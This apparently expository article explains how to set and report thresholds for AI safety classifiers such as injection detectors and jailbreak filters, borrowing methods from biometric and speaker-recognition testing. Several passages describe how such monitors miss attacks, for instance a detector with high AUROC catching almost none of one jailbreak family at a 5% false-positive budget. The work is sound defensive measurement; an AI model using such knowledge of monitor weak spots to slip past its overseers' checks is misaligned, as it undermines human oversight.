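# Setting and Reporting Thresholds for AI Safety Classifiers: What Biometric Testing Offers

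## Scores, thresholds and error rates

A safety classifier is a model that screens an AI system's inputs or outputs for attacks and misuse. It gives each one a score, and a higher score means that the content looks more harmful. The system blocks content that scores above a chosen threshold or sends it to a human reviewer, and lets everything else pass. If the scores of harmless and harmful content overlap, any threshold will flag some harmless content, miss some harmful content, or both. Lowering the threshold stops more attacks but also disrupts more ordinary users.

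Safety classifiers come in three main kinds. An injection detector looks for instructions hidden in text that an AI system reads, such as an email or tool output. A jailbreak filter looks for attempts to get a model to give help that its developer wants it to refuse. A misuse monitor looks for harmful use across conversations or whole accounts, and often passes cases to human reviewers instead of blocking them.

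In *PIDS-Bench*, a set of tests for injection detectors, Shire and Kim (2026) describe the common arrangement, in which the detector screens inputs before they reach the model, blocks those it classifies as malicious and forwards the rest. They point out that a mistaken block can be worse than a mistaken refusal by the model. A user can sometimes get past a refusal by rephrasing, but a blocked input never reaches the model.

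Fingerprint readers and face recognition systems both use scores and thresholds. *A Tale of Two Errors*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains that a phone compares the finger on its sensor with a stored record, computes a similarity score and unlocks if the score clears a threshold. NIST has tested biometric software for decades, and international standards now prescribe how laboratories should measure the errors and what they should publish. Anyone who runs a safety classifier must also decide where to set the threshold and what to tell others about it.

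### Ten messages

Suppose an injection detector scores ten messages between 0 and 1. The five harmless messages score 0.05, 0.15, 0.30, 0.45 and 0.70, and the five attacks score 0.40, 0.60, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95. These numbers are invented, but a harmless message can realistically score 0.70. A simple detector that Shire and Kim trained gave a score of 0.717 to a harmless question about the dangers of one well-known injection phrase, apparently because the question quoted the phrase.

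| Threshold | Harmless messages flagged | Attacks flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 2 of 5 (40%) | 5 of 5 (100%) | 5 of 7 (71%) |
| 0.50 | 1 of 5 (20%) | 4 of 5 (80%) | 4 of 5 (80%) |
| 0.72 | 0 of 5 (0%) | 3 of 5 (60%) | 3 of 3 (100%) |

The second column gives the false positive rate (FPR), the share of harmless inputs that the classifier flags. The third gives the detection rate, the share of attacks that it flags; many papers call this recall or the true positive rate (TPR). The miss rate is one minus the detection rate. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are attacks. Raising the threshold from 0.35 to 0.72 eliminates both false alarms, but the classifier then misses two more attacks.

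An operating point is a threshold together with the false positive rate and detection rate it produces on a stated population. An outsider can learn almost nothing from the threshold alone. Shire and Kim trained one detector five times, changing only the random seed, and each time chose the threshold with the best F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate) on a validation set. The chosen thresholds ranged from 0.010 to 0.904, but performance on the test set barely changed. A developer who publishes only "we flag at 0.5" has given a point on the detector's score scale without the error rates it produces.

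### The ROC curve, and what its area leaves out

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate (FPR) for every possible threshold. Radar engineers developed it in the Second World War. For the ten messages, the curve is a staircase that passes through 60% detection at 0% FPR, 80% at 20% and 100% at 40%. Biometric laboratories usually draw the detection error trade-off (DET) curve instead, which shows the same information but plots misses in place of detections.

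People often summarize the curve by the area under it, called AUROC. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless input. For example, five attacks and five harmless inputs make 25 pairs. If the attack scores higher in 22 of them, the AUROC is 0.88. Assigning scores at random would give 0.5 on average.

AUROC is calculated without a threshold, so it can stay the same even when a classifier catches fewer attacks at a given false positive rate. If, among the same ten messages, the harmless score of 0.45 fell to 0.35 and the harmless score of 0.70 rose to 0.80, the attack would still have the higher score in 22 of the 25 pairs, and AUROC would still be 0.88. But a threshold that flags no harmless message would catch two attacks instead of three.

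A real detector can have a high AUROC and still miss almost all attacks at a particular threshold. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested jailbreak detectors that read a model's internal activations. For one detector on Llama-3 and one family of attacks, AUROC was 0.918, which most readers would consider good. With the threshold set to allow 5% false positives, the detector caught 0.2% of those attacks.

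Both numbers can be right. If every attack in a family scores above 92 of every 100 harmless prompts and below the other eight, the AUROC is 0.92. But a threshold that only five in 100 harmless prompts exceed is higher than all of the attacks' scores, so it catches none of them. Something similar happened with the same attack family on Llama-2, where Tehabsim and colleagues saw detection rise from 11.4% to 100% as the false positive rate went from 5.4% to 7.6%, because most of the attacks scored just below the higher threshold.

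AUROC is still useful for diagnosis. If it is low, the classifier ranks attacks badly and moving the threshold will not help much. If it is high but detection is poor, the ranking is mostly sound, but too many harmless inputs score higher than the attacks for the classifier to catch them within the false positive budget. Tehabsim and colleagues keep AUROC for this purpose and ask for the detection rate on each attack family at a low, stated FPR. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) also reports detection at 1%, 5% and 10% FPR alongside AUROC.

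The main biometric testing standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021), discourages single-number summaries such as the area under the ROC curve. A laboratory that wants an overall figure of merit must derive it from factors that matter in operation, such as the consequences of errors, and report how it did so. The standard also requires anyone who reports the rate of wrongly rejected users to report the rate of wrongly accepted strangers at the same threshold.

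An AUROC measured on one set of harmless inputs is also a poor guide to performance on another. On ordinary test data, the best detector in Shire and Kim's study ranked attacks above harmless inputs almost perfectly, with an AUROC near 0.998. But at a threshold of 0.5, it flagged 31% of harmless prompts from public collections that touched on security. The researchers tried the full range of thresholds, and none kept F1 at 0.95 or higher while cutting that 31% to 10%. Many of these harmless prompts scored above 0.9, in the same range as the attacks, so fixing this requires changing the classifier rather than the threshold.

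### Rare attacks

In the ten-message example half the inputs were attacks. Real traffic looks nothing like that, and the difference falls almost entirely on precision.

If a classifier with a 90% detection rate and a 1% FPR screens one million messages, of which 100 are harmful, it flags 90 of the harmful messages and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Of the 10,089 alerts, 90 are correct, so precision is about 0.9%. A reviewer who spends two minutes on each alert needs about 336 hours to find those 90 messages.

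In general, if the base rate (the share of all inputs that really are harmful) is p, the detection rate is d and the false positive rate is f, then

precision = p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f)

When p is tiny, the share of alerts that are real depends mainly on f. In the example, raising the detection rate from 90% to 100% adds ten real alerts, while halving the false positive rate removes 5,000 false ones. For half the alerts to be real, f would have to fall to about 0.009%, or nine in 100,000.

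This problem arose in computer security long before language models. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson imagined a small office network with a million log records and two intrusions a day, each intrusion leaving traces in ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. Lowering its detection rate to 70% would reduce that share only to 58%. Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for such a system. Studies of operators in power stations and paper mills suggested that people stop trusting a device well before half its alarms are false.

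Shire and Kim did the same calculation for their best detector. With the same model and threshold, its precision fell from 0.893 at 90 harmless inputs to ten attacks to 0.070 at 999 to one. A precision figure therefore means little without the proportion of attacks in the inputs, and test sets tend to have a much higher proportion than real traffic does.

A classifier with 1% precision can still be useful, depending on what follows an alert. If a flag only triggers a slower and more careful automatic check, 10,000 false alarms may be tolerable, but they are not if each one locks somebody's account.

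### Messages, sessions and searches

A false positive rate is always a rate per something, and reports do not always make clear per what. An agent (a model that works through a task in many steps) may read dozens of web pages, files and tool outputs in one session, and an injection detector may score each of them. Let f be the FPR per item and suppose that errors on different items are independent. The detector then raises at least one false alarm in a harmless session of n items with probability

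1 − (1 − f)^n

If f is 1% per item and a session has 50 items, the detector interrupts 39.5% of sessions. Limiting that to 1% of sessions would require an f of about 0.02%.

Independence is a strong assumption, though. Suppose that 2% of users work in computer security, and that the detector flags half of everything in their sessions and nothing in anyone else's. The rate per item is still 1%, but only about 2% of sessions contain a false alarm, with about 25 in each. When errors cluster like this, the formula overstates how many sessions are affected and doesn't show how many false alarms each affected session gets. The practical answer is to count both the false alarms per item and the sessions with at least one. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), a study of injection detectors for agents, gives the false positive rate per tool output and, for one of its harmless sets, also the share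 of tasks with at least one flagged output.

The same formula applies in biometrics when a system searches a database for a face or a fingerprint, with n as the number of people on file and f as the chance that two different people match. NIST gives one in 10,000 as a reasonable rate for a stranger unlocking a phone. If the threshold were set to give that rate for each comparison, the formula implies that about 80% of searches of 16,000 records would wrongly return a match when the person is not on file. Searches of large databases therefore need far stricter thresholds than phones do.

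ISO/IEC allow the formula as a first estimate if the tester checks it against real searches. It held approximately in one face recognition example, with databases of up to 691,282 people. It can fail when comparisons are correlated, because false matches are sometimes concentrated in a few searches. It can also fail because some software does not run a search as a series of separate comparisons, and its false positive rate may not grow with the database at all.

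The choice of unit can also make the same rate look better or worse. Axelsson at one point regrouped the million log records into 100,000 events of ten records each. A false alarm rate of one in 100,000 means ten false alarms a day if the unit is a record, and one if it is an event.

### Setting a threshold from harmless scores

The most common way to choose a low-FPR threshold starts from a budget: the largest false positive rate that the operator will accept. Collect a calibration set of harmless inputs, score them all, sort the scores, and put the threshold where only the budgeted share lies above it. With 1,000 harmless inputs and a budget of 1%, that is the eleventh highest score, since ten inputs score higher. In the notation of Tehabsim and colleagues, with C the calibration set, s(x) the score of input x and α the budget, the threshold is

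τ = Q₁₋α({s(x) : x in C})

where Q₁₋α stands for the (1 − α) quantile, and the system flags any input with s(x) > τ.

The rule requires no attack data, which is convenient because harmless traffic is plentiful and future attacks are unknown. For the same reason, it does not guarantee any particular detection rate, which is the share of attacks that score above τ.

An operator can work out the false-alarm budget from how many alerts its staff can read. If they can read 200 a day and the system handles a million messages a day, the budget is 0.02%. A calibration set of 1,000 inputs is then far too small, because on average fewer than one harmless input in it should fall above the threshold. Phone certification schemes have explicit rules on how large a sample is needed to support a claimed error rate. Speaker recognition tests instead derive the threshold from the weight given to each of the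 two types of error.

After setting the threshold, the operator should measure the realized false positive rate on harmless inputs not used to set it. Reusing the same inputs makes the classifier look better than it is. *Passing the Test You Trained On* sets its 1% threshold on the same harmless inputs it uses for evaluation, and acknowledges that this favors the detectors, since a real deployment would have to choose the threshold in advance.

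Even a sound measurement applies only to inputs like those in the calibration set. If that set contains well-formed questions but real users paste in half-finished code and song lyrics, the realized error rate can differ greatly from the budget. Threshold transfer is the problem of whether a threshold set on one population keeps its error rates on another.

### Translating the biometric terms

Biometric testers have their own names for the two errors, which can mislead readers from AI safety. In biometrics, a "positive" is a match. A match can unlock a phone or, in a police search of a face database, point to a suspect. A false positive could therefore let a stranger into the phone or put an innocent person under suspicion. For a safety classifier, a positive is always an alarm, as it is in the police search.

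| Biometric term | What goes wrong | Counterpart for a safety classifier |
|---|---|---|
| False match rate (FMR), phone unlocking | A stranger opens the phone | Miss rate |
| False non-match rate (FNMR), phone unlocking | The owner cannot get in | False positive rate |
| False positive identification rate (FPIR), database search | A search for someone not on file returns a name | False positive rate |
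| False negative identification rate (FNIR), database search | A search for someone on file does not return that person | Miss rate |

The first row needs a caveat, because laboratories normally measure the false match rate with people who present their own finger or face and don't try to imitate anyone. The ISO/IEC standard excludes deliberate attempts to subvert the system. The false match rate is therefore a miss rate for strangers who aren't trying to fool the system, whereas people who write jailbreaks and injections try hard to do so. Their work is closer to a presentation attack, in which somebody holds a mask, a photograph or an artificial finger up to the sensor. Biometric testers measure resistance to those attacks separately and sort them into species, much as AI researchers sort jailbreaks into families.

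### Three kinds of test

An error rate also depends on where it is measured. The ISO/IEC standard (second edition, corrected version 2024) distinguishes three kinds of biometric test.

A technology evaluation runs algorithms on a stored collection of samples that the algorithms' developers have not seen. Because the collection is fixed, anyone who holds it can repeat the test exactly, which makes this the best way to compare algorithms. The error rates still depend on who provided the samples and the conditions under which they were collected.

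A scenario evaluation tests complete systems on live volunteers in a mock-up of the real setting, such as a row of airport gates in a hall. It can show how the sensor, software and people work together. Another laboratory can repeat the evaluation only to the extent that it can recreate the setting and recruit similar volunteers.

An operational evaluation tests the system in actual use with its real users. It is the only kind of evaluation that shows how the system performs in service, but the tester controls very little, cannot repeat the result, and often does not know who the people in front of the sensor were.

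The division into technology, scenario and operational evaluations carries over fairly well to safety classifiers. A benchmark of stored prompts is a technology evaluation, even if the prompts came from real users. Testing a detector inside an agent on simulated tasks is close to a scenario evaluation. Figures from live traffic come from an operational evaluation, and they have the same weakness as in biometrics, since nobody knows for certain which inputs were attacks.

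That weakness affects the false negative rate much more than the false positive rate. In the example of a million messages, the classifier flags 1.009% of all traffic, and its true false positive rate is 1%. When attacks are that rare, an operator can closely estimate the false positive rate from the share of traffic flagged in the logs. The ten harmful messages the classifier missed are among the 989,911 that passed, so to estimate the false negative rate, the operator has to either look for them with a second detection method or send in test attacks and count how many get through.

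## Speaker recognition tests: setting a threshold from costs

A false positive budget limits one kind of error but does not account for the cost of the other. Researchers in speaker recognition, who build software that identifies people by voice, assign a cost to both. NIST first evaluated such software in 1996, with 10 systems and 4,000 trials. It has held about 20 evaluations in all, according to *A Brief History of the NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluations* (Greenberg, 2024), and recent ones typically involve hundreds of systems and millions of trials. *The 2024 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation* (Greenberg, Diduch and colleagues, 2025) reports that 11 teams from 26 sites took part that year.

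Each trial pairs a voice sample from a known person, the target, with a second recording. The system must decide whether the target is speaking in the second recording. A miss means it fails to detect the target, and a false alarm means it reports the target when only other people are speaking. These correspond directly to a safety classifier's misses and false positives, so the two error types don't have to be swapped as they do for phone unlocking.

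NIST used to require a yes-or-no decision as well as a score on every trial. NIST explained in its 2006 evaluation plan that any speaker detection system needs a threshold, and that finding a good one is "a challenging research problem in and of itself." A team whose system ranked the trials perfectly could still do badly if it set the threshold in the wrong place.

The 2024 rules no longer asked teams for a yes-or-no decision. They asked for a score with a fixed meaning, the log-likelihood ratio, and NIST announced in advance the thresholds it would apply, so teams were still committed to thresholds set before the test (NIST, 2024). Teams received labeled recordings of 20 people for development, then an unlabeled test set that they were not allowed to listen to. Afterwards they could publish their own results but not advertise their rank, and NIST's summary charts leave out the teams' names.

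### Reading a DET plot

*The DET Curve in Assessment of Detection Task Performance* (Martin, Doddington and colleagues, 1997) introduced the DET curve, which plots the miss rate on the vertical axis against the false alarm rate on the horizontal axis. Better systems have curves closer to the lower left. At a given false alarm rate, the system with the lower curve has the lower miss rate. If the curves cross, which system is better depends on the false alarm rate you intend to operate at.

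The axes plot each error rate at its normal deviate, the point on a standard bell curve that cuts off a tail of that size. A rate of 50% is plotted at 0, 10% at −1.28, 1% at −2.33 and 0.1% at −3.09. On an ordinary axis from 0 to 50%, the range from 0.1% to 1% takes up less than 2% of the length. On a normal-deviate axis from 0.05%, where Martin and colleagues cut off their plots, to 50%, it takes up about 23%. This makes it easier to distinguish the curves of good systems, which crowd into one corner of a ROC plot.

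The scale also makes the curves of many speech systems nearly straight over a wide range. If the scores of target and non-target trials both follow bell curves, the DET curve is exactly straight, and if the two bell curves are equally wide, it falls at 45 degrees. The curve would drop steeply where an attack family's scores bunch together, as in the sudden jump in detection that Tehabsim and colleagues found on Llama-2.

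On each curve, Martin and colleagues also drew a circle where a weighted average of the two error rates was lowest and an asterisk at the error rates from the developers' own yes-or-no decisions. The closer the two marks were, the better the developers had chosen their threshold.

### The cost function and its threshold

The weighted average comes from the detection cost function:

C = C_miss × P_miss × P_target + C_fa × P_fa × (1 − P_target)

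Here C_miss and C_fa are the costs of a miss and a false alarm, P_miss and P_fa are the two error rates, and P_target is the assumed share of trials in which the target is speaking. C is the average cost per trial.

P_target is the assumed share of target trials in an imagined application. NIST (2010) warns that it is "definitely not the same" as the share of target trials in the test data. The same distinction is useful for AI benchmarks. A benchmark can contain equal numbers of attacks and harmless inputs, which makes both error rates easier to measure, and its scoring can still weight the errors as if one input in 100,000 were an attack.

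The threshold follows from the costs in a few steps. Given a recording x, answering yes has an expected cost of C_fa × P(non-target | x), and answering no has an expected cost of C_miss × P(target | x). Yes is cheaper when

C_miss × P(target | x) > C_fa × P(non-target | x)

Bayes' rule gives the odds that the target is speaking:

P(target | x) / P(non-target | x) = LR(x) × P_target / (1 − P_target)

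The likelihood ratio LR(x) is how many times more probable the recording is if the target is speaking than if the target is not. Putting the two lines together, the cheapest policy is to answer yes whenever

LR(x) > β, where β = (C_fa / C_miss) × (1 − P_target) / P_target

On the log-likelihood ratio, the threshold is the natural logarithm of β.

| Evaluation | C_miss | C_fa | P_target | β | Threshold, ln β |
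|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 and earlier | 10 | 1 | 0.01 | 9.9 | 2.29 |
| 2010, core test | 1 | 1 | 0.001 | 999 | 6.91 |
| 2024, first setting | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 99 | 4.60 |
| 2024, second setting | 1 | 1 | 0.005 | 199 | 5.29 |

Costs and base rate affect the threshold only through β, so multiplying the cost of a miss by ten has almost the same effect as making targets ten times as common. For a classifier that outputs a probability, the survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) puts the threshold at C_fa / (C_fa + C_miss), which is 0.5 if the two errors cost the same. This works only if the probability already reflects the base rate where the classifier is in use. A likelihood ratio does not depend on the base rate, so an operator can adjust the threshold when attacks become more common without changing the scores.

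To make the cost easier to interpret, NIST divides it by the cost of the better of two trivial policies, always saying yes or always saying no. Always saying no has the lower cost for every setting in the table, so the normalized cost is P_miss + β × P_fa. A value of 1 means the system does no better than never flagging anyone. A system with 20% misses and 0.5% false alarms has a normalized cost of 0.695 when β is 99. Halving the assumed base rate raises β to 199 and the normalized cost to 1.195, which makes the system worse than never flagging anyone.

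### Actual cost and minimum cost

NIST calculates each system's cost at the threshold fixed in advance, which is called the actual cost. It also uses the correct answers to find the lowest cost that any threshold would have given, which is called the minimum cost. Since changing the threshold can't reduce the minimum cost, it reflects how well the system separates the two kinds of trial. The difference between the actual and minimum costs measures how much a badly set threshold added.

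The gap between actual and minimum cost can be small. *Analysis of the ABC classification backends for NIST SRE24* (Cumani, Silnova and colleagues, 2025) describes one team's entry to the 2024 evaluation. The team's main system, trained on the data that NIST prescribed, had an actual cost of 0.530 and a minimum cost of 0.514, so even the best possible threshold would have lowered the cost by only about 3%.

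Raw scores are not log-likelihood ratios, so developers have to calibrate them by fitting a function on labeled trials that converts the scores into these ratios. Cumani and colleagues tried several ways of doing this. One classifier's actual cost was 0.575 when they calibrated it as if 1% of trials were target trials, and 0.616 when they assumed 10%. The minimum cost stayed at 0.572 because the order of the scores had not changed. The wrong base rate alone increased the threshold loss from 0.003 to 0.044.

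However, NIST's minimum cost can reflect threshold problems as well as poor ranking, because it uses one threshold for all conditions together. If recordings from phone calls tend to score higher than recordings from videos, no single threshold suits both, and the resulting loss raises the minimum cost just as poor ranking would. Cumani and colleagues cut one classifier's minimum cost from 0.606 to 0.572 by recalibrating each combination of sources separately. An injection detector that gives source code higher scores than emails would have the same problem, and its developers might retrain the model when separate thresholds would be enough.

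Some studies of injection detectors, such as *Passing the Test You Trained On*, set the threshold on their own evaluation data, so their results are closer to the minimum detection cost than to the actual cost at a threshold fixed in advance. A NIST-style test would make developers commit to a threshold before seeing the labels, and then publish both costs.

### Many costs at once

A developer often has no idea who will use a detector or what errors will cost them. Brümmer and du Preez (2006) proposed a measure for this situation, and NIST adopted it as an extra one the same year:

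C_llr = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over target trials + average of log₂(1 + LR) over non-target trials]

C_llr is 0 for a perfect system and 1 for a system that always outputs a likelihood ratio of 1, which provides no evidence either way. Confident mistakes raise C_llr more than mild ones. A likelihood ratio of 1,000 on a non-target trial adds about 10 to the second sum, while a ratio of 2 adds 1.6. Brümmer and du Preez interpret C_llr as an expected cost over a range of applications, and they split it into a part for discrimination and a part for calibration, much like minimum cost and the gap.

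C_llr averages over many applications, so a method that does better on it can do worse in a particular application. Cumani and colleagues calibrated the same classifier in two ways. One method had the better C_llr, 0.267 against 0.319, but the worse actual cost at NIST's settings, 0.569 against 0.536. Doddington (2012), in *The role of score calibration in speaker recognition*, proposed a modified cost function that concentrates on very low false alarm rates, because intelligence work depends on them. Most safety classifiers that screen ordinary traffic also need low false alarm rates.

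Instead of averaging over settings of the cost function, a report can plot a system's cost across the whole range. *The BOSARIS Toolkit* (2013) introduced software for this, which lets readers find the result for the setting that fits their own application. The plots also show where there are too few test data for a reliable measurement. One team in NIST's 2010 evaluation varied P_target from 0.001% to 50% (*ABC system description for NIST SRE 2010*). Its calibration generally broke down where the best threshold produced fewer than 30 false alarms, consistent with a rule of thumb that a reliable measurement needs at least 30. NIST's new settings that year put so much weight on rare false alarms that it offered an extended test with 6,451,524 trials, compared with 570,176 in the core test.

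By the same rule, an operator who wants to check a false positive rate of 0.02% needs about 150,000 harmless inputs.

### An injection detector at two base rates

The method is not specific to voices, but expected cost is rare in machine learning papers, as Ferrer points out in *No Need for Ad-Hoc Substitutes*. Measures such as the F-score are common instead.

In this invented example, an injection detector's scores for harmless messages and attacks follow two equally wide bell curves, with attacks scoring three standard deviations higher on average, which gives an AUROC of about 0.98. A false alarm wastes $1 of somebody's time, and a missed injection costs $1,000 to clean up. If one message in 1,000 is an attack, β is almost exactly 1 and the best threshold on the log-likelihood ratio is 0. If one in 100,000 is an attack, β is 100 and the best threshold is 4.6. The last two columns give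 the cost per million messages.

| Threshold | False positive rate | Detection rate | Cost with 1,000 attacks | Cost with 10 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.7% | 93.3% | $133,500 | $67,500 |
| 4.6 | 0.12% | 48.6% | $515,200 | $6,300 |
| No detector | 0% | 0% | $1,000,000 | $10,000 |

When attacks are rare, keeping the threshold at 0 gives a cost nearly seven times that of having no detector. The best threshold in that case lets about half of the attacks through, but if attacks are common, its cost is almost four times the lowest achievable. If the detector had produced calibrated probabilities for an even mix of attacks and harmless messages, the best threshold would have moved from 0.50 to 0.99.

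### When nobody knows the costs

NIST can announce what a miss costs, but the operator of an AI system has to estimate it, and for the worst misses nobody can. An injection might make an agent leak a company's customer records, and a jailbreak might help somebody build a weapon. The base rate is about as hard to estimate, since successful attacks may never appear in the logs and attackers do more of whatever works. In the example with rare attacks, raising the cost of a miss from $1,000 to $100,000 moves the threshold from 4.6 back to 0. Anyone could therefore justify any threshold in the table by changing the assumed cost by up to a factor of 100.

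The likelihood ratios are also doubtful. Calibrating them requires examples of attacks, and next month's attacks may differ from those examples. The speakers in NIST's recordings were not studying the detectors and changing their voices to get past them.

One reply is to treat the cost as uncertain. *Cost-Sensitive Classification with Cost Uncertainty* does this in training, replacing a single cost with a probability distribution over costs. This is of limited help in choosing a threshold, because the cost function is linear in C_miss. If the cost of a miss is independent of everything else in the formula, only its average matters, and a small chance of disaster can dominate that average. Suppose we guess that a miss in the rare-attack example has a 1% chance of costing $1 million and otherwise costs $1,000. The average is then $10,990, and our guess has lowered the best threshold from 4.6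 to 2.2, raised the detection rate from 49% to 78%, and raised the false positive rate about tenfold, to 1.3%.

Developers can avoid guessing the costs by publishing results for a range of them, using C_llr or a plot. This suits a developer who sells a detector to many customers. But each customer still has to choose a threshold, and measuring performance at the low base rates that matter most takes a lot of test data.

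The operator can instead fix a false positive budget, as many papers on injection detectors do when they compare detection at a 1% false positive rate. A budget requires no estimate of how harmful a disaster would be. It doesn't state how the threshold relates to harm, but it still implies a weight for misses relative to false alarms, which can be calculated. At a 1% false positive rate, the example detector's threshold corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 12. That threshold minimizes expected harm only if a miss is as bad as about 8,400 false alarms when one message in 100,000 is an attack, or 84 false alarms when one in 1,000 is. If attacks became 100 times as common, an operator who kept the same budget would be giving each miss a hundredth of its previous weight.

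## Phone unlocking: certified error limits, sample sizes and attack types

The damage a stranger can do by getting into a phone depends on what the phone holds, so nobody can put a single figure on it. Phone makers can instead work to fixed limits on each kind of error and have an independent laboratory check that they meet them. The FIDO Alliance, an industry association that sets standards for signing in without passwords, publishes one such set of limits in *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025). Its *Resource Documentation* lists this version, 4.1, as the active one.

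The manufacturer chooses a threshold and hands the system to a FIDO-accredited laboratory. The threshold then stays the same in every test, so the manufacturer can't use a strict one when the laboratory counts strangers who get in and a lenient one when it counts owners who are locked out.

Each participant registers a finger or face and then makes ten attempts to unlock the device, called transactions, with some variation in lighting, pose, finger pressure or similar conditions. A transaction can include several tries but should take no more than 30 seconds. The false reject rate is the share of transactions that fail. The laboratory stores the samples and later compares them with the records of the other participants. The false accept rate is the share that the system accepts in these comparisons.

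| Level | People tested | False accept rate | False reject rate | Success rate of each attack type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | below 1% | below 7% | at most 15% |
| 1+ | 245 | below 0.01% | below 5% | at most 15% |
| 2 | 25 | below 1% | below 7% | at most 7% |
| 2+ | 245 | below 0.01% | below 5% | at most 7% |

These figures come from the document's summary of criteria. A paragraph elsewhere gives the 0.01% limit for levels 2 and 2+ instead, which looks like a drafting error because a test of 25 people could not support that limit. At levels 1 and 2, manufacturers must also attest, based on their own data, that the false accept rate is at most one in 10,000.

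The limits on false accepts and false rejects apply to an upper confidence bound, not to the rate the laboratory measured. FIDO uses an 80% bound, which is above the true rate in about 80% of tests. In a simulation with 298,900 comparisons, a system could make about 23 false accepts, or one in 13,000, before its bound reached one in 10,000. With a 95% bound, it could make only 17.

Registering several fingers makes it easier for a stranger to unlock the phone. The formula for false alarms in a session applies here, with the number of fingers as n, and FIDO requires the combined false accept rate to stay within one in 10,000. A phone that accepts any of five fingers therefore needs a rate of about one in 50,000 for each finger. An operator who runs five safety classifiers and blocks a message if any of them flags it has the same problem with false positives.

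### One limit for every group

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), which set rules for signing in to US government services, require a false match rate of one in 10,000 or lower. The old limit was one in 1,000, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance*.

NIST requires systems to meet the new limit "for all demographic groups", including groups defined by sex and skin tone where these affect performance. They must do so with one fixed threshold, because NIST considers a separate threshold for each group infeasible. NIST also recommends a false non-match rate below 5%, but doesn't mention groups in that recommendation. FIDO's optional test by group covers only the false reject rate, which must be below 6% in each of three age groups, two gender groups and three skin-tone groups.

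NIST's one in 10,000 is also a rate per comparison, while FIDO's is per transaction. If a phone allows three tries in a transaction, and each has an independent one-in-10,000 chance of a false match, a stranger gets in on about three of every 10,000 transactions.

### How many harmless prompts support a claim

Suppose a tester runs n independent trials and sees no errors. If the true error rate is p, the probability of such a clean run is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

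(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. This is the rule of 3. For an 80% bound, the 3 becomes 1.61, the negative logarithm of 0.20. The rule is not specific to biometrics, and a reading list in slides from NIST (2015) includes a 1983 medical article on it called *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything Allright?*

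The rule of 30 is for measuring an error rate rather than showing that it is below some limit. To be 90% confident that the true rate is within 30% of the measured rate, a tester needs to see at least 30 errors. If errors are rare and independent, a count of 30 has a standard deviation of about √30, or 5.5, which is 18% of 30. A 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations either way, which is about 30% of the count.

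For a safety classifier, the trials are harmless prompts and the errors are false positives. The middle columns below give the number of prompts needed to show with 95% confidence that the false positive rate (FPR) is below the limit.

| Limit on FPR | Prompts needed if none are flagged | Prompts needed if ten are flagged | Prompts that produce 30 false positives at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 1,700 | 3,000 |
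| 0.1% | 3,000 | 17,000 | 30,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 170,000 | 300,000 |

The smallest test uses only 300 prompts, but good classifiers often fail it because it allows no false positives. A classifier with a true FPR of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of passing. A developer who wants to support a claim of "below 1%" would do better to plan for 1,700 prompts and allow for a few errors.

NIST's rule on groups is hard to verify by the same arithmetic. If a laboratory tests 245 people and a third of them belong to one skin-tone group, that group has about 82 people, who form 3,321 pairs. Even if no pair matches, the rule of 3 supports a limit of only about one in 1,100 for comparisons within the group. Showing a limit of one in 10,000 would take about 245 people in every group. NIST gives no confidence level for its limit. The Biometrics Security iTC's *Comment Template for* (2023), which commented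 on the first public draft, included the words "with adequate confidence level", but the final text of the limit does not.

### Many comparisons from few people

Both rules assume independent trials, a condition that ISO/IEC (2006) included in the heading above them in its testing standard. Biometric tests break this assumption because they reuse people. FIDO requires at least 245 participants because they form 245 × 244 / 2 = 29,890 pairs, and 3/29,890 is almost exactly 0.01%. But each person is in 244 of those pairs, so the pairs are not independent.

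In an extreme case, a few people in the population would have fingerprints that match everybody's. If a laboratory tests 245 people and finds nobody like this, the rule of 3 shows only that such people make up less than about 1.2% of the population. Up to 2.4% of random pairs could then include one of them and so match, which is about 240 times the 0.01% that the number of pairs suggests. Real fingerprints are nowhere near that bad, but the number of pairs alone cannot rule this case out.

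To allow for differences between people, FIDO requires laboratories to use the bootstrap, a method that estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the data:

1. Draw 245 people at random from the 245 participants, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. For each person drawn, draw 244 records belonging to other people, again with replacement.
3. Draw from that person's own unlocking transactions in the same way.
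4. Calculate the false accept rate for the resulting data.
5. Repeat all of this at least 1,000 times. The system passes if the 80th percentile of the results is below the limit.

If most of the errors come from one participant, the results vary widely, because some of the new samples leave that person out and others include them two or three times. This variation raises the upper bound. The results vary much less when errors are spread evenly across participants.

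Prompts have the same problem, since one user may write hundreds of them. Suppose a developer tests an injection detector on 3,000 harmless prompts, 100 from each of 30 users. The detector flags 30 prompts, all from one user who works in computer security, so the measured FPR is 1%. If the developer treats the prompts as independent, the 95% upper bound is about 1.4%. If the developer resamples by user, the upper bound rises to about 3%, and 36% of the resamples have no false positives because they leave out the security worker. A more precise estimate would require prompts from more users, since more prompts from the same 30 would hardly help.

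Templates can be worse. Developers often produce test prompts by inserting different names, dates and products into a few sentence patterns. A detector may respond almost entirely to the pattern, in which case 3,000 prompts built from 20 patterns amount to only 20 trials. If the detector flags none of them, the test shows only that it flags fewer than about 14% of such patterns. The rule of 3 would suggest an FPR below 0.1% only if the 3,000 prompts were independent.

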